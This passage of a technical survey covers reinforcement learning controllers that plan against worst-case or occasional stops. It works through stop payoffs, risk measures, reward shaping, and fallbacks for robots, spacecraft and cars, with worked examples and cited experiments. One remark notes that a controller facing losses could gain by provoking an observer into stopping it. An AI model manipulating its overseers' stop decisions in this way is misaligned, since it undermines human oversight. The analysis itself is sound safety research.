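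Pronovost and colleagues also let the chance of a stop depend on the state and action, but their learner doesn't know the task reward. Its only feedback is −1 for a stop and 0 otherwise. Many policies can avoid stops, including one in which the lander never lands, so their method, RIFT, starts from an existing policy with some knowledge of the task and penalizes the learner for departing from it. With RIFT, the lander avoided stops and still learned to land.

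RIFT also coped with supervisors who reacted late or stopped the machine at random. It needed little tuning, since penalty weights within a factor of ten of the best one worked nearly as well. RIFT made almost no difference when Pronovost and colleagues started it from a policy that succeeded about half the time and had learned only from stops, and so added no information beyond them. All the supervisors in these experiments were simulated.

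People who decide when to stop a machine can learn too. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, the driving policy stays fixed and the human decides when to take over. The researchers built a car that drove badly only in the leftmost lane and showed 160 participants a summary of five episodes. For each pair of driving scenes, participants then chose the one in which they would take over. Those who had seen a summary selected to be informative were better at finding the scene where the car was about to make a mistake (p = 0.02). If a controller had estimated the stop probabilities before people saw such a summary, its estimates would then be outdated.

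### A stopper who only sometimes gets to act

There is a compromise between an average stop and a worst-case stop. At each step, the stopper gets to decide with probability κ, called the adversary weight, and otherwise the episode simply continues:

r + γ [ (1 − κ) max over a' of Q(s',a') + κ min { G(s'), max over a' of Q(s',a') } ]

With κ = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning, and with κ = 1 it is the full worst-case target. For κ between 0 and 1, it matches the robust Markov decision process described earlier, with κ as the upper limit on the chance of a stop. If the true chance never exceeds κ, a controller that has learned the correct values will get an average return at least as high as those values.

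Unlike the full worst-case target, this target lets the controller start long jobs. Suppose a job gives a reward of −3 now and +10 after n steps, with no discounting and a stop payoff of zero. Its value is −3 + 10(1 − κ)ⁿ, so the controller will accept a wait of up to 119 steps with κ = 0.01 and up to 11 steps with κ = 0.1. Because κ applies to each step, it has to be adjusted for how often the machine makes decisions. A robot that switches from 10 decisions per second to 100 needs a κ about a tenth as large, or it will plan for ten times as many stops per minute.

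### Where random and hostile stops part

The softened target is similar to the target for random stops, and often identical. Let M be the continuation value of the next state. With a random stop, the controller values that state at M − p(M − G). With an occasional stopper, the value is M − κ(M − G) if M is above G, and M otherwise. So if p = κ, the two targets differ only in states where continuing is worse than being stopped.

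The four reward sequences show the difference, again with γ = 0.9 and a stop payoff of zero:

| Option | Random stop, p = 0.4 | Stopper, κ = 0.4 | Random stop, p = 0.6 | Stopper, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest (−3, +10) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Steady (+1, +1) | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Delayed harm (+5, −8) | 0.68 | −2.2 | 2.12 | −2.2 |
| Idle (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With random stops at p = 0.4, the option with delayed harm is worth 0.68 because the episode may end before the harm arrives. A worst-case stopper lets the harm happen, so the option is worth −2.2 for any κ. Both controllers invest while the chance of a stop is below about 0.51. Above that, the controller facing a worst-case stopper switches to the steady option, while the one facing random stops takes the immediate reward of 5 and risks the later harm.

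That gamble is reasonable if the stop cancels the harm. If the harm still happens after the controller has stopped, a stop payoff of zero is wrong.

If no reward is negative and G is zero, continuing is never worse than a stop, so random and hostile stops with the same probability lead to the same policy. This holds in the theory of Tennenholtz and colleagues, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. They argue that avoiding stops helps a controller earn reward, because one that runs longer can collect more. With negative rewards this argument may fail, and a controller facing heavy expected losses could gain by annoying the observer until the ride ends.

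### When an adversary takes the controls

The nearest experiments on the adversary weight use a different adversary. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, assume that an attacker takes control of the next action with probability κ and chooses the worst one:

r + γ [ (1 − κ) max over a' of Q(s',a') + κ min over a' of Q(s',a') ]

The attacker can steer the machine into danger but doesn't end the episode. As with the stopper, the learner calculates the effect of an attack from its own table, so training requires no actual attacks. Klima and colleagues prove that the estimates converge for any fixed κ.

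They tested the method in two grid worlds, with a penalty of 1 for each move and 100 for a wrong step. In the first, the controller had to move past a cliff. In the second, two learners jointly steered a robot around puddles, and ordinary Q-learning found a six-move path. With κ = 0.01, the path was the same length but stayed further from the puddles. With κ = 0.1, the robot took a detour that added two moves.

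When κ matched the true attack rate, the method beat ordinary Q-learning and two related methods in the puddle world at every rate from 0.1% to 20%. On the cliff, which has few safe routes, it sometimes only matched the alternatives. Klima and colleagues also kept κ at 0.1 while varying the true rate from 2.5% to 20%. The method still did best in the puddle world, which suggests a rough estimate of the attack rate can be enough.

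These results don't carry over to a stopper. Every move in the cliff task has a negative reward, so with a stop payoff of zero, ending the episode would always benefit the controller. A stopper would therefore never end it, and the controller would learn the same path along the edge as with ordinary Q-learning.

### Planning for the worst fraction of outcomes

Another compromise is to estimate the probabilities but consider only the bad outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result in the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 0.05 it averages the worst 5% of runs, and with α = 1 it is the ordinary average.

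Suppose investing has a 10% chance of a stop after the first reward, ending at −3 if stopped and at 6 otherwise. In the worst quarter of runs, 40% end at −3, so the CVaR for α = 0.25 is 2.4, compared with 1.54 for the steady option. Investing remains the better choice until α falls below about 0.2. With delayed harm, the worst runs are the ones without a stop, so the CVaR is −2.2 for any α up to 0.9, and maximizing CVaR avoids this gamble, which random stops encourage.

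*ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) shows how to train for CVaR with an adversary that changes the probabilities of the next state and has a budget η for the whole run. Suppose η is 4 and the adversary makes a fair coin certain to land tails. This doubles the probability of tails, so the budget halves to 2, which is enough to do this once more. If the adversary makes an outcome less likely and it happens anyway, the budget grows. The policy that does best against the strongest such adversary is the one with the highest CVaR for α = 1/η. A designer who cares about the worst 5% of runs (α = 0.05) therefore sets the budget to 20.

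The experiments used a grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for hitting lava and a small penalty for every step. One move in ten was random, so the shortest path, which ran along the lava, was risky. Godbout and colleagues trained ten controllers for each of three values of α (1, 0.04 and 0.01). The learned paths moved further from the lava as α fell. With α = 0.04, they were closer to the best possible path than those of an established CVaR method. With the other two values, both methods were slightly too cautious. A few runs of each method failed to learn a good path.

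The adversary used most of its budget at the start, next to the lava. With a large budget, it also made random moves rarer in safe areas, which left more of it for the end of the path, where the lava was close again.

The proof that training converges assumes that the rewards and transition probabilities are convex functions, which Godbout and colleagues call restrictive. Training with this kind of adversary also requires a simulator in which the adversary can read and change the transition probabilities. The controller chooses actions based only on the current state, although the best policy for CVaR may depend on what has happened so far.

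Godbout and colleagues criticise methods that limit the adversary separately at each step, because the adversary can then make the worst allowed change at every step. This problem also affects the softened stopper. Suppose the power fails in one in 10,000 runs, and each run has 100 steps. An adversary with a budget of 100 can raise the chance of a failure to at most 1% per run, but a stopper with κ = 0.01 gets at least one chance to act in 63% of runs.

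Newer work gets a similar effect without a second player. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use the entropic risk measure, which gives extra weight to bad totals:

−(1/β) ln E[ e^(−βX) ]

X is the total reward of a run. The value approaches the ordinary average of X as β approaches 0, and the worst possible total as β grows. In the example with a 10% chance of a stop, investing is worth 4.6 with β = 0.1 but −0.7 with β = 1, while the steady option is worth about 1.8 in both cases.

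The change to Q-learning is small. The learner moves its estimate by η(1 − e^(−βz)) instead of ηz, where z is the target minus the current estimate. With β = 1 and η = 0.1, a result that is 2 better than expected raises the estimate by 0.09, and one that is 2 worse lowers it by 0.64. A stop is one of the possible transitions, and it leads to a state where nothing more happens. Su and colleagues prove that the method converges when the values are stored in a table and z stays within set limits. If β is too large, the value can fall to minus infinity.

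Both risk measures, unlike the softened stopper, can account only for stops that are already in the data or the simulator. If the training runs contain no power failures, even a budget of 100 leaves the probability of a failure at zero, and the controller will start the repair as though the power could never fail.

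## How the payoff at the stop shapes behaviour

A worst-case controller needs no data on how often the power fails, but someone has to decide what a half-finished repair is worth when it does. This value, the stop payoff G, largely determines whether the controller behaves timidly, recklessly or sensibly.

The four reward sequences from earlier show how much depends on it. With a payoff of 0, the controller takes the steady option. The table gives the worst-case values for three other payoffs, each applied in every state. (All calculations with these sequences are illustrative.)

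| Option | G = −10 | G = −5 | G = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest (−3, +10) | −12 | −7.5 | 2.4 |
| Steady (+1, +1) | −8 | −3.5 | 1.9 |
| Delayed harm (+5, −8) | −4 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Idle (0, 0) | −9 | −4.5 | 0 |

The controller picks delayed harm if G is below about −3.6, the steady option if G is between −3.6 and 5.4, and investing if G is higher. The rewards, the discount factor and the learning rule are the same throughout.

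### A payoff of zero

Because later gains can't make up for earlier losses when G = 0, the controller collects rewards as early as it can. It also puts off penalties. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 8 lowers the value of an action by 7.2 if it comes at the next step, but by only 2.8 if it comes ten steps from now.

The controller will still spend money to prevent a loss. Suppose it can pay 1 now to avoid that bill of 8 due in ten steps. It will pay, because paying is worth −1 and not paying is worth −2.8.

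The agent also avoids states from which a loss is likely, even when the average outcome is good. Suppose a shortcut has a 90% chance of leading to a guaranteed gain of 10 and a 10% chance of leading to a guaranteed loss of 50. Without discounting, the shortcut is worth 4 on average. The stopper ends the episode before the gain but lets the loss happen, so the worst-case value is −5.

### The same penalty everywhere

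A designer who wants the controller to take stops seriously might set G to −10 in every state. This penalty makes the controller short-sighted, and it chooses delayed harm. Because the penalty is worse than anything else that could follow, the stopper stops the controller after the first reward, whatever it has chosen. Every option loses the same 9, so the choice depends only on the first reward. The later harm of −8 has no effect on the choice because the controller's calculation assumes a stop before then.

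A harsh penalty can work well if the controller can avoid it. In one experiment, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained controllers to steer a simulated vehicle, ten with a low penalty for leaving the safe region and ten with a high one, and tested each for 1,000 episodes. The worst low-penalty controller had no safe episodes. All ten high-penalty controllers were safe in every episode, but their average position error was 1.13 metres, compared with 0.68 metres for the low-penalty controllers. The experiment had no stopper, and the penalty was for leaving the safe region rather than for being stopped.

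A stop payoff can guide behaviour in the same way if it is low only where a stop does real damage. If G is −10 halfway through delayed harm and 0 everywhere else, delayed harm is still worth −4, but the steady option is worth 1 again, so the controller chooses it.

### A robot that loses a motor

In Mguni's example of actuator failure, G(s) is the most the robot can still earn with its remaining motors. This payoff is high when the robot is on level ground and low when it is halfway up a ladder.

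Suppose a robot earns 10 for reaching a goal, with γ = 0.9, and one of its motors may fail. The road takes four steps whether or not the motor fails. The stairs take two, but if the motor fails after the first step, the robot has to climb back down and take the road, which adds five steps. The road is worth 7.3 either way, while the stairs are worth 9 if the motor lasts and 5.9 if it fails. The worst-case controller therefore takes the road, where the remaining motors are enough.

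This kind of payoff also makes the game simpler than it looks. A damaged robot can choose only from some of the intact robot's actions. If the motor is certain to fail at the next step, the continuation value is the highest r + γE G(s') over all actions. G(s) is the highest value of the same expression over fewer actions, so it can't be larger. It follows that G itself solves the recursive equation, and the stopper loses nothing by breaking the motor at once. The worst-case target becomes

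r + γ G(s')

The controller therefore uses the vulnerable motor only for what it can achieve in a single step, including moves to places where a damaged robot would do well. (This derivation is not taken from Mguni. It assumes a single fault that is known in advance, is permanent, and leaves the rewards unchanged.)

When several faults are possible, G(s) is the lowest return over all the faults that could occur in s, and the stopper may have a reason to wait. Suppose a robot can do a job with either arm and a stop can disable one of them. At the start, losing the left arm hardly matters, because the robot can use the right. Once the robot has moved into a corner where only the left arm fits, it can't finish the job if it loses that arm.

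In *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained robots, including a three-fingered hand that had to turn a valve, against an adversary that chose which joints failed but not when. Each fault lasted for the whole episode. The training program tried each joint failure in turn, kept the one that did the most damage, and then looked for a second to add to it. The learner practised with that combination for a while before the search began again.

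On the real hand, the resulting policy coped with most pairs of broken joints, while a standard learner failed. With random noise added to every movement, it succeeded in 77% of 30 attempts, against 10% for the standard learner. Training produced a successful policy only when the learner was told which joints were broken. The tests suggest that preparing for the worst fault helps, but they don't show whether it also helps to prepare for the fault happening at the worst moment.

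### How good the fallback is

The right value of G depends on how well the robot can act after the fault. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) measured how much a better policy can recover. In their simulations, each joint has a health between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of each command it carries out. A neural network estimates the health of every joint from the last ten steps and passes the estimates to the policy.

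They compared this policy with one trained only on healthy robots and one that practised with the same faults but received no estimates. The table shows average returns with damaged joints, and the success rate for stacking cubes:

| Task | Trained on healthy robots | Trained with faults | Also estimates joint health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Go2 (four legs), flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
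| Cassie (two legs), flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Robot arm, stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

If a designer estimated the stop payoff for Cassie by running its usual policy with damaged joints, the estimate would average 14.9, although a better policy earns 52.1. A worst-case controller using the lower estimate would avoid many situations that the robot could have survived. The better policy beat the usual one in only 84% of Cassie's fault conditions. The two payoffs are averages over sampled faults, and G could be much lower at the worst moments.

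When the robot can diagnose its fault, a separate policy for each type of fault may work even better. In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) found that these specialised policies consistently outperformed a single policy of comparable size. The designer would then have one fallback value for each type of fault.

### Spacecraft that lose thrust

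Some spacecraft have weak engines that must run for weeks at a time, so an outage often interrupts a planned burn. *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events* (Sinha and Beeson, 2025) gives an example in which a spacecraft needs 2,038 kg of propellant and 225 days to reach an orbit near the Moon. After a simulated 60-hour outage near the start, the recalculated route used only 8 kg more propellant and arrived five days earlier than planned. A large fixed penalty would have greatly overstated the harm of that outage. But an outage of the same length during a flyby might end the mission, so the payoff has to depend on the state.

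*Bi-Level Optimal Control Framework For Missed-Thrust-Design* (2025) builds the recovery into the original plan. An inner calculation finds the best recovery for each outage considered, and an outer calculation chooses the route taking those recoveries into account. The inner result serves as G. The paper also derives a limit on the outage length for which its approximations hold, but in its tests this limit did not fully determine whether the spacecraft could recover.

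The fallback depends on what still works after a failure. *OrbitTAMP* (2026) requires that a spacecraft that loses all control at any planned point of its approach can drift for a whole orbit without a collision, which the planner checks at 50 moments. *A Comparative Study of MINLP and MPVC Formulations* (2025) also considers a partial failure, after which the remaining thrusters must be able to steer the craft clear of the space station. That requirement closely resembles the one for Mguni's robot. For aircraft, *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications* (2026) treats landing after a propulsion failure as itself a zero-sum game, with an adversary working against a safe landing.

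Sometimes no fallback is good enough. In *Low-thrust Interplanetary Trajectories with Missed Thrust Events*, Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2025) planned a 470-day flight, assuming at most one engine outage. They point out that after some outages the spacecraft can't reach its target, whatever the original plan. A stopper that could choose such an outage would make every plan fail, so the worst case would no longer distinguish between plans, much as happens with a uniform penalty.

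Carpentier and colleagues therefore required only a minimum probability of reaching the target. The lowest-fuel plan that ignored outages already had a 93.7% chance. Raising the requirement to 95% increased the fuel used on a flight without an outage from 320 kg to about 321 kg, excluding any fuel for a recovery. Above about 96%, fuel use rose much faster. The safer plans kept the engine at full power until later in the final burn, then reduced it. If an outage came before the reduction, the spacecraft could make up the lost thrust during the period planned for reduced power.

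### Driving so that a stop remains possible

An automated car's usual fallback is to come to a safe halt, for example on the hard shoulder. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses the industry's term for this, a minimal risk condition. Under fail-safe planning, the car enters only states from which it can come to a safe halt, but it doesn't have to plan on stopping. *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) requires only enough room to brake. It rejects a rule that every short-term plan must end at a standstill, because such a rule would severely limit performance.

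*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) applies two tests to every stretch of a planned route. The car must avoid collisions if other traffic behaves as predicted and nothing appears from a hidden area. At the end of the stretch, it must also be able to brake safely to a halt whatever other road users, including any it can't yet see, do within the assumed limits. Among the plans that pass both tests, the planner picks the one that performs best in the predicted case.

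They simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill, where the visible distance falls from 50 to 15 metres. The car wants to drive at 15 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and starts braking 0.2 seconds after the decision to stop. By a rough calculation, it needs 25.5 metres to stop from that speed, and it has to slow to about 11.3 metres per second to stop within 15. Nyberg and colleagues compared three planners:

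- One ignored hidden traffic. It kept its speed and could not stop in time when a stationary car stood behind the crest.
- One ignored hidden traffic but had a safety filter. It drove normally for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not there was a car ahead. On the empty road it then sped up rapidly until the filter stepped in again.
- One applied both tests while planning. It slowed down early, never needed the filter, and could still stop for the hidden car.

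This was a single simulated one-lane scenario, and the car planned its route without learning. It still shows the advantage of considering the fallback during planning instead of checking for it afterwards.

A stopper's payoff G can express the same idea if it is higher than any possible return in states from which the car can stop safely, and extremely low in all others. The controller can then plan a long journey in the ordinary way as long as it keeps a safe stop available, much as with the learned payoff in the joint method of Rao and colleagues. This payoff does not account for the inconvenience of a safe stop, such as leaving passengers on the hard shoulder short of their destination.

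*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that supervises automated driving programs. In a simulated benchmark, it raised the share of routes that each of the three tested programs completed successfully. Most of the newly successful routes had previously ended in collisions. On some other routes, the system avoided a collision but then found no acceptable way to continue, so the car stayed where it was. Stopping can also be dangerous. The review of contingency planning warns that a fail-safe manoeuvre may cause a collision if other road users break the rules.

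Better fallbacks give the controller more freedom. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, a hand-derived fallback policy could bring the simulated vehicle to safety from 22.7% of the states tested. A learned policy could do so from 32.6%, including 99% of those the hand-derived policy could handle. The controller also gains freedom when it plans for a narrower range of behaviour from other drivers. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) plan for the range of acceleration each nearby driver has shown so far, instead of the full range that driver's car is capable of. They enlarge the range whenever the driver goes outside it. The controller can still be unprepared the first time this happens, unless the initial range already includes the most extreme manoeuvres.

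### What unfinished work is worth

Many interrupted jobs leave something of value, such as a half-built wall or a saved draft, and this salvage value is another natural choice for G. If the half-finished investment is worth 4, its worst-case value rises from −3 to −3 + 0.9 × 4 = 0.6. The investment breaks even with doing nothing at a salvage value of about 3.33, and overtakes the steady option at about 4.44 if the payoff elsewhere stays at 0. At 10 or more, a stop does no harm, so the investment has its ordinary value of 6.

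The same calculation works for longer jobs. In a job without randomness, a controller that could otherwise earn 0 will start only if the salvage value at every later stage is at least its total loss so far. Suppose a job gives a reward of −1 at each of three stages and then a reward of 10, with no discounting. Salvage values of 1, 2 and 3 are just enough for the controller to start. With values of 1, 0 and 3, the stopper would stop the job after the second stage, leaving the controller with −2.

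This lets designers get long jobs done without weakening the stopper. They can rearrange the work so that what has been done so far is never worth much less than the effort spent on it. For example, a maintenance robot could replace one valve at a time and close the pump after each, or save its measurements as it goes.

The salvage value has to match what the half-finished investment is actually worth at the stop. If the designer enters 5 but the investment is worth nothing, the controller's calculated worst-case return is 1.5, while its actual return could be −3.

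### Reward shaping can change the payoff by accident

Designers often add small rewards for progress, because a learner rewarded only at the end of a long task may take a long time to discover the reward. Potential-based shaping does this without changing the best policy. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), which is higher closer to the goal, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s'.

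Over a whole episode, these additions almost cancel. The Φ(s') added at one step is subtracted again at the next, so if the stopper ends the episode at step τ, the extra reward adds up to

γ^τ Φ(s_τ) − Φ(s₀)

The second term depends only on the starting state, so it can't affect any decision. The first depends on where and when the episode stops, and it has the same form as the stop payoff in Mguni's performance function. Shaping therefore has the same effect as raising G(s) to G(s) + Φ(s). To keep the original game, the designer has to lower the stop payoff by the same potential:

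G'(s) = G(s) − Φ(s)

Every combination of policy and stopping rule then has its old payoff minus Φ(s₀). With any other payoff, some stopping rules gain or lose relative to others, and the best policy may change. (States where the task itself ends need a potential of zero, because their value is fixed at zero.)

Suppose the designer gives the half-finished investment a potential of 5 and all other states 0. The rewards for investing change from −3 and +10 to 1.5 and 5. An ordinary learner still values the option at 1.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 6. But if the stop payoff stays at 0, the worst-case value rises from −3 to 1.5, and the controller now prefers investing to the steady option. The progress reward makes the controller act as if stopping at the half-finished investment were worth 5, when it is actually worth 0. Lowering the stop payoff there to −5 returns the worst-case value to 1.5 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.

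### When the sign of the reward decides

Adding the same number c to every reward is a special case of shaping, with a constant potential of −c/(1 − γ). This does not change the best policy if episodes can never end. If they can end, the designer has to raise the value of every ending by c/(1 − γ) to keep the best policy the same. The effect of a zero payoff at the stop therefore depends on whether ordinary rewards are above or below zero.

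*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks that isolate this effect. In both, an agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or end the episode early by moving to a third. The tasks differ only in their rewards, which are all +1 in EarlyTerm+ and all −1 in EarlyTerm−. The best policy is therefore to keep going in EarlyTerm+ and to end the episode at once in EarlyTerm−. The agent, not an adversary, decides whether to stop early.

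The tasks expose a common fault in imitation learning, in which a program infers rewards from an expert's behaviour. Many implementations give every ending a value of zero, even though the rewards they infer may be mostly positive or mostly negative. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of the GAIL algorithm. Two matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour in EarlyTerm−, because they prolonged every episode. The third ended episodes early, so it succeeded in EarlyTerm− and failed in EarlyTerm+. An implementation can therefore look skilful only because its bias suits the task.

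With γ = 0.9 and no time limit, a stopper changes what the agent should do in EarlyTerm+. If the stop payoff is 0, continuing is worth 1, because the stopper ends the episode right after the next reward. Leaving is also worth 1, so neither choice is better. If the stop payoff is −1, continuing is worth only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the controller leaves voluntarily to avoid the penalty, even though every step would have paid +1. A softened stopper with an adversary weight κ below 0.5 would remove this incentive, and so would any positive stop payoff.

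A payoff that is too high also causes problems when the learner itself decides whether to stop. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) includes a maze in which a model can either try for the goal or fall back to a safe square for a fixed reward. With a fallback reward of 0.1, the model stopped using the fallback and made many errors. With 0.3 or more, it soon always fell back. It kept doing both only at 0.2, which was close to its initial success rate, and even then it stopped improving. If reaching the goal pays 1, an attempt was worth about 0.2 at the start, so any higher fallback reward made falling back worth more than trying before the model had learned to reach the goal reliably.

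A worst-case controller has no incentive to seek the payoff at a stop, G, because the stopper never stops when that payoff is better than continuing. If G is too high, the controller has no protection against stops.

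## Where the caution costs too much

If the stop payoff is zero, a controller that plans for the worst stop turns down any job whose costs come before its reward. Suppose a job costs 1 per step for n steps and then pays R. The stopper lets the controller pay all n costs and ends the episode just before the payment, so the worst-case value of the job is

−(1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1)) = −(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

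R does not appear in this formula. With n = 10, γ = 0.99 and R = 100, the job has an ordinary value of about 80.9 and a worst-case value of about −9.6. Raising R to a million changes only the first number. An agent that can idle for a reward of 0 therefore never starts. (This job and the calculations about it are illustrative.)

The refusal depends on idling carrying no penalty. If each idle step has a penalty of c and finishing the job would end it, idling forever is worth −c/(1 − γ), or −100c here, and the controller starts work once c is above about 0.096. Real machines often lose something while they wait, such as when a leak gets worse, and including these losses in the reward function will prevent some refusals. A penalty that doesn't reflect a real loss would also get the controller to work, but it would push the controller into jobs that aren't worth the risk.

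Supporters of the worst-case approach can reply that the designer has described the job wrongly. The controller will start if the designer assigns a salvage value to unfinished work or lets the stopper act only some of the time. This is a good reply, but both corrections require knowledge that the worst-case approach was meant to make unnecessary.

### What limited caution costs

Planning for a weaker adversary loses only a limited amount of reward. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) proves this for machines that run indefinitely and earn between 0 and 1 per step. The adversary can move at most a fraction σ of the probability from some next states to others. The best average reward per step that a controller can guarantee against it is at most σH₀ below the best average without an adversary, where H₀ measures how much the starting state affects the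 total reward. If the worst start earns 20 less in total than the best one, and σ is 0.001, the difference is at most 0.02 per step. The cautious policy also loses at most this much when there is no adversary, because its guarantee covers the ordinary environment.

When the stopper is unrestricted, σ = 1, and the bound is useless because H₀ is at least 1 and no reward exceeds 1. The theory also assumes that the long-run average doesn't depend on the starting state, which fits a machine that restarts after each stop but not one that stops for good.

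A limit on the adversary can also be too loose to have any effect. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) gives the threshold for limits based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the rarest possible outcome of any action has probability p, a limit of log(1/p) is enough for the adversary to make the worst outcome certain. For p = 1% that is about 4.6. At or above this limit, the controller maximises the lowest total it could possibly receive, as in Heger's method, and ignores how likely each outcome is. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, mention experiments by Gaskett in 2003 in which pessimism this extreme did more harm than good.

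### Ties between very different futures

A worst-case controller may also fail to distinguish a good option from a much better one. When the stop payoff is zero, a reward of 1 followed by 0 and a reward of 1 followed by 100 both have a worst-case value of 1, because the stopper ends the second sequence before the 100 arrives.

Such ties are likely to be common. If G is the same everywhere, all states in which continuing is better than being stopped have the same worst-case value. Any two actions that lead to such states and have the same immediate reward therefore tie, and the choice between them may depend on which one comes first in the code.

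Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study ties of this kind. One of their examples is a drone in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't react to the drone's policy, so it makes little sense to ignore how the drone would do in better weather. They say that one policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every set of probabilities the environment might have, and better under at least one. They look for a policy that has the highest worst-case return and that no other policy strictly dominates. Such a policy always exists if the adversary can choose separately in each state. They find it as follows:

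1. Find the policies with the highest worst-case return.
2. If there are several, keep those that do best under the most favourable probabilities.
3. If there are still several, keep those whose return rises fastest as the probabilities start to move from the worst case towards the best.
4. If that isn't enough, keep those whose return falls most slowly as the probabilities move away from the best case.

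Abate and colleagues tested the second step in a grid where a robot sometimes slips and stays where it is. For each direction, the robot could choose between an action with a known chance of slipping and one whose chance was uncertain but never higher. The two were equally good in the worst case, but the uncertain one could do better otherwise, so it was the better choice. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing such models, mostly kept whichever action came first in the model. On a grid with 10,000 cells, it chose the better action in 85% of cells when that action came first and in 21% when it came second. With the second step added, it chose the better action in every cell, and the running time rose from about 50 seconds to about 55. The grid was built to produce ties, so the test doesn't show how much harm ties do in ordinary problems.

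With a stopper, it is safer to break ties by the ordinary value, which assumes no stops, than by "the most favourable probabilities". Those would imply a helpful stopper that ended the episode whenever this spared the controller a loss, so a reward of 5 followed by a loss of 8 would count as 5. If breaking ties by the ordinary value leaves a single policy, no other policy can strictly dominate it, because a dominating policy would also have the highest worst-case return and would do at least as well without stops, so it would have survived the tie-break too. The controller can learn the ordinary values in a second table from the same experience, considering only the tied actions. It would then choose the sequence with the 100.

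Tie-breaking does not help with the ten-step job, because idling is strictly better in the worst case, or with near-ties, such as a reward of 1.01 followed by nothing against 1 followed by 100. Abate and colleagues suggest, as future work, choosing among all policies whose worst-case return is within some tolerance ε of the highest. To allow the ten-step job, ε would have to be at least 9.6, the amount the controller could lose, so setting ε means deciding how much one is prepared to lose. The tolerance should apply to the whole episode, because a tolerance of 0.1 at every decision can add up to a loss of 10 when γ = 0.99.

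### Actions the learner never tries

Low value estimates can keep a learner from finding better actions. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) describes a choice between two actions, one worth 0.1 and the other 1, with both estimates starting at 0. A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate picks the first one at random. This raises that action's estimate above 0, so the learner repeats it forever. If the first pick is the action worth 0.1, the learner never tries the one worth 1.

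This can happen without a stopper, since the cause is a low estimate for something untried. But under the worst-case target, a large delayed reward also doesn't raise the earlier estimates, so a learner that has found one returns to it only by chance and collects little data about that part of the environment.

Pessimism about the unknown makes more sense for a learner that has only a fixed set of recordings. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such a learner can't test a promising guess, so optimism would lead it to choose actions the data hardly cover. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that one classic form of this pessimism amounts to giving every untried action the lowest possible reward. The drawback is that the learner avoids poorly recorded regions even if they are excellent.

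For learners that can still experiment, Rashid and colleagues keep the low estimates but add a bonus that shrinks with N(s,a), the number of times the learner has tried action a in state s:

Q⁺(s,a) = Q(s,a) + C / (N(s,a) + 1)^M

With C = M = 1, one try of the worse action gives it a score of 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, while the untried action scores 1, so the learner tries that next. Rashid and colleagues also add the bonus to the Q-learning target, which draws the learner back to states where it still has something to try. Against a stopper, this second use would mostly fail, because the minimum limits the target to r + γG(s') however large the bonus in the next state is.

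Exploration is therefore better kept out of the worst-case table. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a cautious policy but collects data with a separate one, which favours actions that might have a high reward and a low safety cost. Q-learning permits this because it can learn about one policy from another's data. *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Bounded Uncertainty Models* (2025) calculates upper and lower bounds for each Q-value from a set of plausible models. It directs the learner to uncertain or promising actions, and the Q-values still converge to the correct ones.

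Exploration can itself be cautious. In *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), the exploration policy maximises the probability of reaching unfamiliar actions under the worst plausible model. But reaching an unfamiliar action reliably doesn't make it safe to try, and one bad experiment on a real machine may damage it too badly to continue.

Cohen and Hutter's solution is a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe. Their agent takes enough of the most probable world models to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case return among those models. When the mentor seems likely to do better, the agent lets the mentor act and learns from the result. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent is a theoretical ideal, intractable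 to run in general, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it will find rewards the mentor never shows it.

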